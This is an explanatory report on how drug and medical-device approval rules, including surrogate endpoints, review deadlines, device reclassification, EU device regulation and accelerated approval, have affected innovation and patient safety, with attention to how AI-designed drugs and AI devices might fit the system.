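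Blood cancers had 112% more trials than other cancers with similar survival rates. The difference appeared mostly among cancers that patients live with for a long time, where a surrogate could save the most time. Among cancers that kill quickly, blood cancers had about as many trials as others. If blood cancers were just easier to study, they should have had more trials at every survival rate. It is still possible that slow blood cancers in particular offered better targets. For example, a single abnormal gene drives chronic myeloid leukaemia, which gives drug designers an unusually clear target.

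The 112% that Teslo cites as extra private investment refers to the number of trials, including those funded by governments and charities. The pattern is stronger for private trials, though, with a survival rate 10 points higher associated with about 13% fewer private trials and 8.6% fewer publicly funded ones. Among trials with a known funder, almost all that lasted more than 20 years had public funding. The six drugs the FDA had approved to prevent cancer all depended on publicly funded trials or surrogate endpoints.

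Budish and colleagues estimate that getting drugs to market one year sooner would raise research investment by 7–23%. They also find that survival improved more between 1973 and 2003 for the blood cancers where surrogate endpoints saved time than for other cancers. If it had improved as much for those other cancers, Americans diagnosed with cancer in 2003 would have lived about 890,000 more years in total.

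The figure of 890,000 years assumes that other cancers could have surrogates as good as blood counts, which the bevacizumab case shows may not be true. It is therefore a rough estimate of what good surrogates might achieve, not of what FDA could have gained by accepting whatever markers were available.

### Ten times as many candidates

These changes sped up or slowed development by months or a few years, or changed its cost by a factor of about two. If AI produced ten times as many good candidates, that would be a much bigger change than any of them. No past episode involved such an increase, and the number of applications fell after the 1992 law.

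The cancer study suggests how much more companies might invest if approval became faster. If each year saved raised investment by 7%, saving all eight years of trials and review would multiply it by about 1.7. At 23% a year, investment would rise about fivefold. These figures extrapolate far beyond the evidence, and nobody can test a drug instantly. But even the larger figure falls short of a tenfold rise, so faster approval alone would probably not produce one.

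The cost of testing would matter more if AI supplied many more drug candidates. In the 1960s, doubling the cost of a new drug roughly halved the number that could be developed on a given research budget. If testing each candidate costs as much as before, a company with ten times as many candidates needs ten times the money to test them all. A rule change that halved the cost per drug would therefore be worth more with 500 good candidates waiting than with 50.

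The user-fee law is the most useful precedent for a surge, because extra reviewers do shorten queues. The breakthrough scheme would be harder to expand. Among the new drugs in the study whose companies applied after the scheme began, about a quarter had the designation, and each needed time from senior officials. With ten times as many promising drugs, officials would have to spend far more time on them, or companies would get less advice. We can learn little from either law about shortages of patients and hospitals, which more reviewers cannot fix.

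Governments may also be slow to act when a remedy exists. FDA's average review had reached 27 months by 1967, although companies were introducing far fewer new drugs than before. Congress did not pass the user-fee law until 25 years later.

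## What happened when device rules were tightened or loosened

Changes in drug law usually affect every new drug at once, so researchers have few unaffected drugs to compare them with. Device rules allow better comparisons. The FDA requires much more evidence for some classes of device than for others, and it occasionally moves one type of device to a lower class while similar types stay where they were. For many years, Europe also approved the riskiest devices on less evidence than the US required, so the same product often went on sale under two sets of rules.

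### The first device of its kind

A company that seeks approval for the first device of a new type has no earlier application to learn from. Stern's *Innovation under Regulatory Uncertainty* (2017) compared these pioneers with the companies that followed them, using FDA approvals from 1977 to 2007. The pioneers waited 7.2 months (34%) longer for approval, which implies roughly 28 months rather than 21. Stern puts the cost of this delay at 7% or more of the total cost of bringing a high-risk device to market. Earlier studies of drugs, by contrast, had found that the first drug of its kind had an advantage at the regulator.

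Stern found that approval times had little to do with how novel the technology was, and that they fell once FDA published clear guidelines for a type of device. Much of the pioneers' wait therefore seems to come from not knowing which tests FDA will want. The delay may also keep small companies from going first, according to Smith School of Business' *Counting the Costs, and Opportunities, of Medical Tech Regulation*.

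FDA may wait to publish guidelines until it has seen enough applications to know what to ask for, so its growing experience could explain part of the speed-up. Even so, this looks like one of the easier delays to shorten, because with a guideline companies know what evidence to submit, and the standard isn't lowered.

### Moving a device type to a lower class

Moving down a class can save a company a lot of money. In a 2010 survey of 204 mostly young companies, FDA-related costs averaged $75 million for premarket approval, the usual route for class III, and $24 million for 510(k) clearance, the usual route for class II. Makers of most class I devices only have to register.

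Rogers (2025), *Regulating the Innovators*, studied what happened after FDA moved device types down a class. Soft contact lenses, for example, moved from class III to class II in 1994, after nearly a decade of delay. Rogers compared each type with others that stayed in their class, such as similar products or types with a comparable history of patents and new products. He examined 12 types that moved from class III to II and several dozen that moved from II to I. For the first group, he excluded moves that companies had requested, since a company is most likely to ask when it already has a product in mind. The reclassified types and their comparison types had followed similar paths for about a decade beforehand, which supports the comparison.

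| Outcome | Class III to II | Class II to I |
|---|---|---|
| Patents | 140–337% more (new products rose by a similar amount) | 62% more, but possibly by chance |
| Firms new to the market | 600% more | 72% more |
| Prices of procedures using the device | No clear change | 32% lower |
| Hospitalisations reported to FDA | No clear change, possibly a rise | 61–71% lower |

The 600% increase started from a low base. A typical class III device type attracted about one new firm every ten years before the change and about seven every ten years afterwards. Submissions rose most among the least experienced firms, by about 850%, compared with 50% among the most experienced. This fits the evidence that FDA's advice on breakthrough drugs helped inexperienced companies most.

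The price result is less certain. Rogers used a language model to link device types to procedures in insurance claims, but this produced usable links for only 15 types that moved from class II to I. When human coders made the links, for 48 types, the estimated price fall was about 14%. His estimates for moves from class III to II have also changed between versions. ProMarket's *For the FDA, Fewer Regulations Can Create Safer Products* (2023) reported a price fall of roughly 35%, while the 2025 version reports none.

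### Lawsuits in place of approval

Rogers attributes the surprising drop in injuries after deregulation to liability, a company's risk of having to pay damages to people its product harms. In the 1990s, many makers of class II devices could defend themselves in court by pointing to FDA clearance. Moving a device to class I removed that defence along with the review, so its maker had more reason to prevent injuries itself.

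If lawsuits made the devices safer, large companies should respond more than small ones, because a small company can go bankrupt instead of paying. Rogers found that large firms became more than twice as likely to file a patent that mentioned safety, and that injuries fell more among large firms than small ones. In 2015, FDA moved some device types to class I after their makers had already lost the legal defence, and injuries did not fall. This suggests that lawsuits, not competition or new designs, had made the earlier devices safer.

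Hospitals and companies do not report every injury, but Rogers argues that a change in reporting habits would have shown up in 2015 too. He also found similar results for injuries per procedure, where he had the data.

The move from class III to II is more worrying. Those devices kept their legal protection, and in his preferred comparison hospitalisations seemed to rise, though not by enough to rule out chance. Fiedler called these injury results mixed and somewhat noisy in *Comments on “Regulating the Innovators”*, a discussion of an earlier draft. With only 12 device types, a moderate increase in harm could easily go undetected.

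Rogers also found that older device types did better after moving to a lower class. He estimates that a move from class III to II no longer raises the share of serious injuries once a device type is about 30 years old. For a move from class II to I, the threshold is about 63 years, but that figure is weak because on another measure of injuries the link with age could easily be chance. More than 80% of today's class III types are over 30 years old. Moves from class III to II also produced the most new patents when the device type was young, so a lower class seems riskiest for the types where it would encourage the most invention.

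Insurance could make liability work better for small firms. Rogers suggests requiring them to carry it, so that insurers, who would have to pay for injuries, have a reason to check the firms' safety.

### How much testing is best for a stent?

A coronary stent is a small tube that holds open a narrowed heart artery. *Regulating Innovation with Uncertain Quality* (Grennan and Town, 2020) uses monthly data on the stents hospitals in the US and the European Union implanted from 2004 to 2013. Both regions required evidence of safety, but the US also required proof of effectiveness, usually from a large randomised trial.

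European doctors could choose among 39 stents on average, compared with 11 for American doctors. Stents that reached both markets arrived in Europe 10 months earlier. But companies had published a trial for only 20% of the stents sold solely in Europe, and those trials averaged 280 patients. By comparison, companies had published a trial for 85% of FDA-approved stents, and those trials averaged 1,313 patients.

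Grennan and Town then looked at how European doctors used stents that were in American trials. Use of these stents rose and became steadier as the trials went on, which suggests that doctors were learning from the results. Use of other stents neither rose nor became steadier. Doctors seemed to learn almost nothing just from implanting stents, and nobody was systematically recording which stent each patient received and how the patient fared.

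The model that Grennan and Town built from these data gives each stent an unknown quality. In simplified form, the remaining uncertainty after T extra months of trials is:

uncertainty = 1 / √(a + bT)

Here a is how much doctors know after Europe's tests, and b is how much more they learn each month. Setting a to about 28 and b to about 1.8 reproduces the published figures below, which assume a fixed range of stents.

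| Testing | Uncertainty about quality | Patients who get a stent instead of another treatment |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.31 | 12.5% |
| Europe's requirement | 0.19 | 24.0% |
| 6 more months | 0.16 | 26.4% |
| 12 more months | 0.14 | 27.9% |
| 18 more months | 0.13 | 29.0% |
| 30 more months | 0.11 | 30.3% |

Testing makes doctors more willing to use stents, but each extra month adds less than the one before. Each month also delays patients' access and costs the maker about $1.6 million. Grennan and Town estimate that trials 16 to 17 months longer than Europe required would maximize the combined benefit to patients and makers, raising it by about 4–6%. US practice was statistically indistinguishable from this optimum. The gain from extra European testing falls to 1–3% after counting what European doctors already learn from American trials.

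The best trial length depends heavily on how uncertain doctors are initially. If stents varied half as much in quality, almost no testing beyond what Europe requires would be worthwhile. The same would be true if trials cost five times as much and companies could drop out. Better records after sale would also justify shorter trials. If doctors learned as much from ordinary use as from trials, at no extra cost, the extra trials would be unnecessary and the total benefit would be up to 18% higher.

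Rogers's results do not necessarily contradict this, because the two studies examined different things. Grennan and Town took the set of invented stents as given, so they did not count stents that companies might have developed if testing were cheaper. Counting them would probably make the best trial shorter. Rogers studied mostly familiar products, and a new trial of those would provide less new information than a trial of a new stent.

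### Europe's tighter rules

The EU adopted its Medical Device Regulation (MDR) in 2017, after scandals over faulty breast and hip implants. It replaced the rules under which European patients had received new stents first. According to *The European Medical Device Ecosystem* (Azamatov, Sadenova and Boldyryev, 2026), the MDR requires companies to provide stronger clinical evidence and to keep collecting data after a device goes on sale. It also covers more software and puts many existing products into higher risk classes. Devices already on the market need new certificates, even if patients have used them for decades.

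The number of notified bodies, which issue these certificates, fell just as their work increased. A 2024 survey by the trade association MedTech Europe put the average time to certify a device at 19–22 months. Companies typically waited three to six months for a review to start and, after a positive recommendation, about four more for the certificate. The survey was voluntary, MedTech Europe's members favour lighter rules, and some of the figures don't add up. But the long queues are a good example of a throughput limit, which a surge of AI-designed devices could also run into.

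**Withdrawn products.** Some companies stopped selling older, low-profit devices because new certificates would cost too much. Shortages and withdrawals of critical devices followed the new rules, according to the Council of the EU's progress report *Regulation to simplify rules on medical and in vitro diagnostic devices* (2026). Surveys show that withdrawals affect rarely used and older devices most, but nobody knows how many products disappeared because no public record links individual certificates to what hospitals can still buy. A European database could eventually provide such a record, but the relevant parts became mandatory only in May 2026.

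In a survey that Azamatov and colleagues cite, European manufacturers reported that they increasingly seek their first approval and launch outside the EU. This reverses the pattern that Grennan and Town saw with stents. But the evidence is a single voluntary survey, and where companies launch products may not indicate how many they develop.

EU lawmakers have extended the transition to the new device rules several times to prevent shortages. Companies that applied in time now have until the end of 2027 to get new certificates for their riskiest devices and until the end of 2028 for most others. Some products can therefore stay on sale under the old rules for more than ten years after the EU adopted the new ones.

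The MDR is weaker evidence than Rogers's reclassifications because it applied to every device in the EU, leaving none there for comparison, and because the pandemic and a shortage of computer chips disrupted supplies in the same years. Industry figures show the market growing 4–8% a year for implants and 15–20% for digital health and wearables. Implants face much stricter rules, but they are also an older and larger market, which could also explain their slower growth. We don't know how many injuries the MDR prevented, so we can't yet say whether it was worth its cost.

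The EU is now loosening some of these rules. From February 2027, a new regulation will give notified bodies at most 260 days in total for the main steps of an assessment, not counting a limited number of pauses. From 2028 they must publish how long their assessments take, which will provide the first figures that don't come from industry surveys.

In December 2025 the European Commission also proposed a wider revision, with lighter requirements for well-established technologies and faster routes for breakthrough devices and devices for rare conditions. Member states broadly support it, though several worry about the combined effect of so many simplifications. In *MDR/IVDR revision* (2026), MedTech Europe urges Parliament and the member states to adopt it. Parliament's public health committee kept most of the proposal and made some changes, according to RAPS's *EU Parliament’s public health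 committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions*. Redacción Médica's *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos* (2026) reported in late November that the full Parliament would vote in December. The revision cannot become law until Parliament and the member states agree on a text.

### From contact lenses to AI

Engineers often improve devices through many small changes, and software makers do so even faster. When a small change requires as much review as a large one, the burden is heavier on products that change often. In the 2010 survey, 510(k) clearance delayed a product by ten months on average. If a company improved its software every three months and needed a new clearance each time, patients would always be using a version about three updates old.

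Rogers's largest effects may not apply to AI devices, because they came from removing the need for premarket approval, which few AI devices have to go through. Shermatov, Robin and Geuna (2026), in *AI Innovation and Firm Performance in the Medical Device Industry*, counted 1,247 AI-enabled devices on FDA's list in December 2025, about 94% of them with 510(k) clearance. Exempting these devices from clearance would be closer to a move from class II to class I, which had a smaller and less certain effect on patents. Most types of AI device are also far younger than 63 years.

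Liability may also protect patients less well when AI software makes the mistake. Everyone in the room can see a ventilator tube break, but if software misses a small tumour, the patient may not find out for years and may never learn that the software was at fault.

Drugs raise this problem more often because a swallowed drug usually spreads through the whole body and can harm organs far from the disease, while many devices act on one part. If the harm is a common illness, like the heart attacks in the romosozumab trials, a court cannot easily tell whether the drug caused it. Removing approval would also give drug makers less new incentive to be careful than it gave device makers in the 1990s, because US patients can already sue makers of brand-name drugs for inadequate warnings, even when FDA has approved the label, under the 2009 Supreme Court decision *Wyeth v. Levine*.

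The stent results carry over to drugs somewhat better. Grennan and Town compare Europe's stent requirements to phase 1 and 2 drug trials, and the additional US requirements to phase 3. Their model suggests that phase 3 trials could be shorter if AI made a drug's quality easier to predict. But the model treats quality as a single number, and they caution that drugs with significant side effects would need one that separates benefits from harms.

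## What approval testing catches and what it misses

How much patients lose from a shorter trial depends on what a longer one would have found. Trials and reviews have stopped some very harmful products and let others through, and the records of both are incomplete.

### Thalidomide

West German pharmacies began selling thalidomide, a sedative that many women took for morning sickness, in 1957. In September 1960, Richardson-Merrell applied to sell it in the US. Frances Kelsey, the FDA doctor reviewing the application, thought the safety data were poor. She kept asking for more, and each request restarted the FDA's 60-day deadline to object. Early in 1961 she read in a medical journal that long-term users had suffered nerve damage, and she asked for evidence that the drug was safe in pregnancy. The German maker withdrew it that November, after doctors linked it to babies born with missing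 or shortened limbs. Thalidomide harmed about 10,000 children worldwide.

FDA later found 17 US cases of thalidomide birth defects. Some were children of mothers who had obtained the drug abroad. Others occurred because Merrell had given about 2.5 million tablets to more than 1,000 doctors to try on patients. The law did not yet require an investigational new drug application (IND) for such testing. West Germany had several thousand cases, and the US had more than four times as many births, so even a year of American sales would probably have harmed thousands of children.

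Kelsey's requests kept the drug off the American market long enough for the birth defects to become visible elsewhere. Neither she nor any trial discovered them. That protection works only for a country that approves drugs after others do, and the US now usually goes first. According to the FDA, 32 of the 46 novel drugs it approved in 2025 had not yet been approved in any other country.

### Promising drugs that failed

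*Failure of Investigational Drugs in Late-Stage Clinical Development* (Hwang et al., 2016) followed 640 new drugs that entered late-stage trials between 1998 and 2008. More than half, 344, failed. Of those, 57% did not work well enough and 17% had safety problems, much the same reasons as for the failures of 2013 to 2015.

FDA's *22 Case Studies Where Phase 2 and Phase 3 Trials Had Divergent Results* (2017) describes drugs, vaccines and two stents whose early results were good enough to justify a large trial but did not hold up in it. Fourteen did not work, one had a safety problem, and seven had both faults. Two of the products increased the frequency of the problem they were meant to prevent. FDA picked these cases from a larger pool, so they illustrate how early results mislead but not how often. The table shows four of them. The torcetrapib figures come from the phase 3 report by Barter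 and colleagues (2007).

| Product | Early result | Phase 3 result |
|---|---|---|
| Bitopertin, for schizophrenia | Over 320 patients, eight weeks: symptoms such as social withdrawal fell 25% more than on placebo | Over 1,800 patients, a year or more: no clear benefit in two of three trials |
| Brivanib, for liver cancer | 55 patients, no comparison group: tumours shrank or stayed stable in 28 | Over 1,100 patients: median survival 9.5 months, against 9.9 on the existing drug, with worse side effects |
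| Capsaicin patch, for nerve pain from HIV | 12 patients, no comparison group: most had much less pain | 800 patients: relief in one trial, none in the second |
| Torcetrapib, for preventing heart disease | Raised "good" cholesterol by roughly half | 15,067 patients: 93 deaths, against 59 without it |

Small trials mislead for several reasons. A company continues only with drugs that did well in phase 2, and some of those did well by chance. Every patient in brivanib's first trial took the drug, so the trial could not show whether the drug had kept tumours stable. Torcetrapib improved cholesterol, a surrogate endpoint, but increased deaths.

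A failed phase 3 trial prevents harm or waste only if many patients would otherwise have taken the product. Many probably would have taken torcetrapib, since millions of people already took cholesterol drugs. The trial had 34 extra deaths among about 7,500 patients taking the drug in roughly a year and a half. At that rate, a million similar patients taking it for a year would have had about 3,000 extra deaths, though the true figure could be much lower or higher. The capsaicin trials probably prevented less, because FDA had already approved the patch for pain after shingles and doctors may prescribe an approved drug for other conditions.

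Two other products on the list did reach patients before their large trials ended. One was recombinant factor VIIa, a clotting drug that FDA had approved for haemophilia and that surgeons began using for other kinds of bleeding. Logan, Yank and Stafford (2011) estimated that 97% of its 18,311 uses in US hospitals in 2008 were for unapproved purposes. In a phase 2 trial of patients with bleeding in the brain, about 18% of those on the drug died, against 29% on placebo. The phase 3 trial, with 841 patients, found that the drug did not improve survival or reduce disability, and found more arterial clots at the higher dose.

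European hospitals were already implanting the other product, the CoStar stent, when results from the trial meant to support its US approval came out in 2007. Within eight months of treatment, 11% of CoStar patients had a serious heart problem, against 6.9% of those with an established stent. The maker then stopped selling it. American patients outside the trial avoided that risk because FDA had asked for evidence that European regulators did not require.

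### Vioxx

The FDA approved Merck's painkiller rofecoxib, sold as Vioxx, in May 1999, six months after the company applied. Its trials had been mostly short because patients can tell quickly whether a painkiller works. Vioxx was supposed to be gentler on the stomach than older drugs, and in 2000 a trial of 8,076 people with arthritis confirmed that it was. But 0.4% of the patients on Vioxx had heart attacks, against 0.1% of those on naproxen, an older painkiller. Merck argued that naproxen protected the heart. The trial had no placebo group, so it could not show whether Vioxx raised the risk of heart attack or naproxen lowered it.

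Vioxx's heart risk became clear in a trial Merck was running to see whether the drug prevented growths in the bowel. The trial lasted about three years, and half of its 2,586 participants took a placebo. Forty-six people on Vioxx had a heart attack, stroke or similar event, against 26 on placebo, and the gap appeared only after about 18 months. Merck withdrew the drug in September 2004, by which time about 20 million Americans had taken it. A study led by an FDA scientist (Graham et al., 2005) estimated that Vioxx had caused 88,000 to 140,000 extra cases of serious heart disease in the US. The range is approximate because it comes from applying the risks seen in trials to the number of prescriptions.

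The bowel trial was not unusually large, and a placebo trial of the same size and length before approval would have had a fair chance of revealing the harm. But it would also have kept Vioxx from patients with arthritis for about three more years. A faster response after approval would have helped too. FDA added information about heart risks to the label in 2002, two years after the first warning sign. GAO, the US Congress's audit office, reported in 2006 that FDA lacked a clear and effective process for decisions about drugs already on sale. In 2007 Congress gave FDA the power to order safety studies after approval.

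### How often problems appear later

Downing and colleagues (2017) followed 222 new drugs for a median of 11.7 years after the FDA approved them between 2001 and 2010. About a third of the drugs (71) had at least one safety event. The 123 events included 61 new boxed warnings, the most prominent kind on a US drug label, 59 FDA safety announcements and only three withdrawals by companies. The first event typically came 4.2 years after approval.

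Other studies report very different shares because they count different safety actions. An FDA list of 314 new drugs submitted from 1993 to 2004 records withdrawals for safety reasons and new boxed warnings. *How safe are new drugs?* counted only withdrawals in Canada. Mooghali, Wallach and colleagues (2026), in *Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval*, also counted ordinary warnings added to the label.

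| Source | Drugs | What counts as an event | Share with an event |
|---|---|---|---|
| *How safe are new drugs?* | Approved in Canada, 1990–2009 | Withdrawal | 4.2% |
| FDA | 314 submitted in the US, 1993–2004 | Withdrawal or new boxed warning | 11% |
| Downing and colleagues | 222 approved in the US, 2001–2010 | Withdrawal, new boxed warning or safety announcement | 32% |
| Mooghali and colleagues | 52 cancer drugs with accelerated approval, 2011–2020 | Any of these, or another new warning on the label | 69% |

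Without the ordinary label warnings, the figure for the cancer drugs would be at most 12 of 52, or 23%. Many of these events are not mistakes by the reviewers. A new warning may describe a side effect too rare to show up in any trial of reasonable size, and doctors can still use the drug, with more care.

Counts of safety actions after approval also depend on how closely researchers study each drug. Mooghali and colleagues found later safety actions for 12 of the 13 drugs whose FDA-required studies after accelerated approval had to include safety analyses, compared with 24 of the other 39. A drug with no safety actions may therefore be safe, or nobody may have studied it closely. Trends are hard to interpret for the same reason. Reports of side effects in Canada rose ninefold from 1998 to 2011 while prescriptions only doubled, yet the share of drugs withdrawn did not change. *How safe are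 new drugs?* suggests that monitoring may not have improved as reports increased, or that it may have improved while reviews before approval became less strict.

Staff cuts may make American counts harder to compare with earlier ones. *Innovative strategies for early detection of cardiotoxicity* reports that FDA's Division of Drug Information, which handled safety concerns from health professionals, lost 75–90% of its staff in 2025.

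Approval also depends on honest data. FDA approved Tavneos for a rare inflammation of the blood vessels in 2021. According to Prime Therapeutics' *Trending Topics & Drug Approvals* (2026), FDA now says that staff who knew which patients had received the drug altered the trial results to make it look effective. The agency has concluded it can no longer support the claim that Tavneos works. Amgen, which now owns the drug, said in January that it did not intend to withdraw it and knew of no problems with the patient data.

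### Metal hips

Surgeons implanted about 93,000 ASR hips, made by Johnson & Johnson's DePuy, before a worldwide recall in August 2010. In many patients, the metal ball and metal cup moved against each other and shed particles that damaged the surrounding tissue. About one patient in eight needed another operation within five years.

FDA had cleared the main version of the hip, the ASR XL, through the 510(k) route without a clinical trial. Ardaugh, Graves and Redberg (2013) traced its chain of predicates back more than five decades, through 95 devices, including some metal-on-metal hips from before 1976 that surgeons had abandoned because they failed too often. Each step in the chain could look reasonable even though nobody had tested the final design in patients.

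A trial would probably have caught the ASR hip's high failure rate. If 13% of ASR hips and 4% of ordinary ones fail within five years, the events formula used for trials that count deaths or fractures gives a requirement of only about 23 failures. That means following roughly 450 patients for three years, or possibly more if failures come late. Australia's joint registry, which records nearly every hip replacement in the country, flagged the ASR in 2007, three years before the recall. Such registries can partly make up for a missing trial, but only after thousands of people have the implant. FDA has required premarket approval for metal-on-metal total hips since 2016.

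Most cleared devices cause no such trouble. Zuckerman, Brown and Nissen (2011) examined 113 recalls from 2005 to 2009 in which FDA judged that the device could cause serious injury or death. About 71% of the recalled devices had gone through 510(k) clearance and 19% through premarket approval. But far more devices are cleared than approved, so an individual approved device was far more likely to face such a recall. This does not show that a full review fails to help, because approved devices are riskier to begin with.

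Comparing the US and Europe gives better evidence of the effect of testing. Thomas Hwang and colleagues (2016) studied 309 new devices approved in the US or Europe. Regulators later issued a safety alert or recall for 27% of those approved first in Europe and 14% of those approved first in the US. Europe's looser evidence rules may explain the difference, but companies may also have chosen Europe first for devices that were harder to prove safe.

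### Do deadlines make approvals less safe?

Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist at Harvard, suspected that reviewers hurried as deadlines set under the 1992 user-fee law approached. He, Evan Zucker and Jerry Avorn compared drugs approved in the two months before a deadline with drugs approved at other times. They reported in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2008 that 14% of the drugs approved just before a deadline later had a severe safety problem, meaning a withdrawal or a new boxed warning, compared with 3% of the others.

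FDA said it could not reproduce these numbers. A deputy director also objected that most new drugs win approval at or just before the deadline, according to Fierce Pharma's *On-deadline drug data disputed*. But the list FDA published puts 88 of the 314 drugs in that group, although it leaves out drugs that needed more than one round of review. In the agency's comparison, companies had withdrawn 5.7% of the deadline drugs and 2.7% of the others, and 11.4% of the deadline drugs and 8.4% of the others had received new boxed warnings. These differences are small enough that they could easily be due to chance.

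Carpenter admitted that his team had missed four or five boxed warnings but said that FDA had missed many too. KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines* gives his corrected figures as 15% for drugs approved soon before deadlines and 5% for the others.

The two sides hardly disagree about the deadline drugs. Counting each drug on FDA's list once, 13 of the 88 deadline drugs (15%), including Vioxx, had a withdrawal or new boxed warning, which matches Carpenter's figure. They disagree about the comparison group, where 23 of the 226 drugs on FDA's list (10%) had one of these outcomes, while Carpenter's 5% implies about 11. Eight of those 23 were psychiatric drugs that received boxed warnings in 2005 and 2006, when FDA was putting warnings on whole classes of such drugs. A class-wide warning is little evidence of how carefully any one drug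 was reviewed. But the deadline group includes class warnings too, such as those the diabetes drugs Avandia and Actos received on the same day in 2007.

Even by the FDA's count, the deadline drugs did worse on both measures. The list includes only 11 withdrawals, too few to reliably detect a doubling of the risk, so it doesn't show that deadlines were harmless.

Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2012), in *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*, re-examined the question using drugs approved from 1993 to 2007. After adjusting for the disease, the drug's novelty and the company's experience, they found that drugs approved just before a deadline had 3.3 times the odds of a later boxed warning and 6.9 times the odds of withdrawal, though the second figure rests on very few drugs. They also showed that the deadlines changed FDA's behaviour. Once the law was in force, a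 priority drug still under review was about eight times as likely to win approval in month six, the deadline month, as in month four. Before the law, approvals did not bunch this way.

Reviewers may leave drugs that worry them until last, which would produce the same pattern without any rushing. Carpenter and colleagues partly address this by comparing deadline approvals with approvals at the same stage of review before 1992, and they still find more problems with the deadline approvals. They suggest that deadlines weaken the last stage of a review, when officials settle the label and plan how to manage known risks.

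Studies by other researchers give this some support. Downing and colleagues found that safety events were 1.9 times as frequent for drugs approved near a deadline, but only about half as frequent for drugs that the FDA reviewed in under 200 days. A quick decision therefore doesn't seem dangerous in itself, perhaps because reviewers decide fastest when the evidence is clear.

Safety problems found after approval vary among FDA's faster programmes, which 33 of the 46 novel drugs of 2025 used. Mostaghim, Gagne and Kesselheim (2017) found that drugs in any of these programmes had 48% more changes to their most serious label warnings than other drugs. Pink Sheet's *Accelerated Approval, But Not Other Expedited Programs* describes a study that found more later safety changes only for accelerated approval. Downing and colleagues also found 2.2 times as many safety events for drugs with accelerated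 approval. In the study that Pink Sheet describes, drugs tested on fewer people before approval generally did not have more safety events later. That is reassuring about smaller trials, although fewer people may also take those drugs after approval, which makes problems harder to notice.

### The record of accelerated approval

FDA's *CDER Drug and Biologic Accelerated Approvals Based on a Surrogate Endpoint* (2025) lists 333 accelerated approvals granted by the end of June 2025. Most of the recent ones are for cancer drugs, usually granted because tumours shrank. If the company's later confirmatory trial succeeds, FDA converts the approval to a regular one. If the trial fails, the company is supposed to withdraw the drug for that use.

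Two recent studies counted the outcomes of the cancer approvals. *Factors in Time to Full Approval or Withdrawal for Anticancer Medicines* (Tibau, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) covers the programme from its start to 2022. *Costs and benefits of early access to new cancer drugs* (Naci, Shahzad and colleagues, 2025) covers most approvals from 2012 to 2020, so the two overlap. Each approval is for one use of a drug, and some drugs have several.

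| | Tibau and colleagues | Naci and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Years of accelerated approval | 1992–2022 | 2012–2020 |
| Status as of | August 2024 | November 2024 |
| Accelerated approvals | 166 | 90 |
| Converted to regular approval | 102 (61%) | 51 (57%) |
| Withdrawn | 30 (18%) | 16 (18%) |
| Still unconfirmed | 34 (20%) | 23 (26%) |
| Converted, with a proven gain in survival | 34 | 25 |

Conversion often does not mean that patients live longer. In the newer group, FDA converted 26 of the 51 approvals based on another surrogate. Some of those drugs may still help. Some confirmatory trials have no comparison group, and in others, patients in the comparison group may switch to the new drug, which hides any difference in survival. Quality of life improved in 14 of the 35 confirmatory trials that reported on it.

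Unproven drugs also stay on sale for years. The median time from accelerated approval to conversion to regular approval was 3.1 years, and the median time to withdrawal was 3.8 years. Conversion took 2.8 years when the confirmatory trial was already under way at accelerated approval and 5.6 years when it was not. Congress responded in December 2022 by letting FDA require that the trial start before accelerated approval.

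Naci and colleagues also estimated what early access did for patients in Medicare, the US insurance programme for people over 65. About 179,000 of them received a drug between its accelerated approval and the final decision. Together they gained about 76,000 years of life, an average of five months each. Three uses of drugs for melanoma and lung cancer accounted for 68% of the gain, and nearly half the uses produced none. Medicare spent an extra $20.1 billion, or about $263,000 per year of life gained. This cost ranged from $26,000 for melanoma to $4.5 million for breast cancer. Breast cancer drugs that extended survival left the early-access period after 16 months on average, while those that didn't stayed in it for 36, so most patients with early access received drugs that did not extend life.

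These estimates assume no gain where survival data are missing, which may be too pessimistic. They also leave out younger patients and people in other countries who got the drugs sooner because the FDA acted first.

The Alzheimer's drug aducanumab (Aduhelm) shows what can happen when doctors and insurers do not accept the surrogate. Biogen stopped two identical phase 3 trials in 2019 because they seemed bound to fail. When the remaining data came in, one trial showed 22% slower decline at the high dose and the other showed no benefit. In November 2020, ten of FDA's eleven outside advisers voted that the evidence was insufficient, and the other was uncertain. FDA gave the drug accelerated approval in June 2021 anyway, because it cleared amyloid plaques, and allowed Biogen until 2030 to finish a confirmatory trial. Brain scans had shown swelling or small bleeds in about four in ten patients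 on the high dose, against one in ten on placebo, though many of them had no symptoms.

Biogen first priced Aduhelm at $56,000 a year. Medicare decided to pay for it only inside clinical trials, few patients took it, and Biogen gave it up in 2024. Insurers therefore prevented most of the cost and harm that approval might have caused. The surrogate, amyloid clearance, may yet prove partly right. Lecanemab, a later drug that clears amyloid, slowed decline by 27% in a trial of 1,795 people, and FDA gave it regular approval in 2023. That benefit is modest, and critics doubt that patients would notice it.

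### What safety records leave out

Companies drop many compounds because they expect them to fail FDA's tests, and nobody counts the injuries those compounds would have caused. Products that need no approval give a rough idea of the harm untested products can do. A 1994 law lets American companies sell dietary supplements without proving that they are safe. Ephedra, a herbal stimulant, was a popular weight-loss supplement until FDA banned it in 2004, after reports linked it to about 155 deaths. A company seeking approval for ephedra as a drug would have had to measure its effects on the heart first. The comparison is loose, since many supplements do nothing and drug companies would still fear lawsuits if approval were not required.

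FDA's reports also miss deaths from waiting. They describe people who took a drug, so they leave out a patient who dies of melanoma two years before a good treatment arrives. Researchers estimate that Medicare patients gained 76,000 years of life from early access, which is a rare estimate of what patients would have lost by waiting. They could make it only because the drugs eventually reached the market and later trials measured survival. No such results exist for drugs that companies never developed.

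## AI-designed drugs and AI medical devices in the approval system

Most of the products in those safety records predate modern AI. More than a hundred drugs that AI helped design have since entered human trials, and FDA has authorised more than 1,600 medical devices that use AI. The drugs must pass the same trials as any other drug, but few of the devices have gone through a clinical trial.

### What counts as an AI drug

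Many news outlets have called zasocitinib, a psoriasis pill from the Japanese company Takeda, an AI-designed drug. In a phase 3 trial that Takeda reported in June 2026, more than 35% of patients on the pill had completely clear skin after 16 weeks. That was over two and a half times the rate for deucravacitinib, an approved rival. The FDA accepted Takeda's application in September and aims to decide in the first quarter of 2027.

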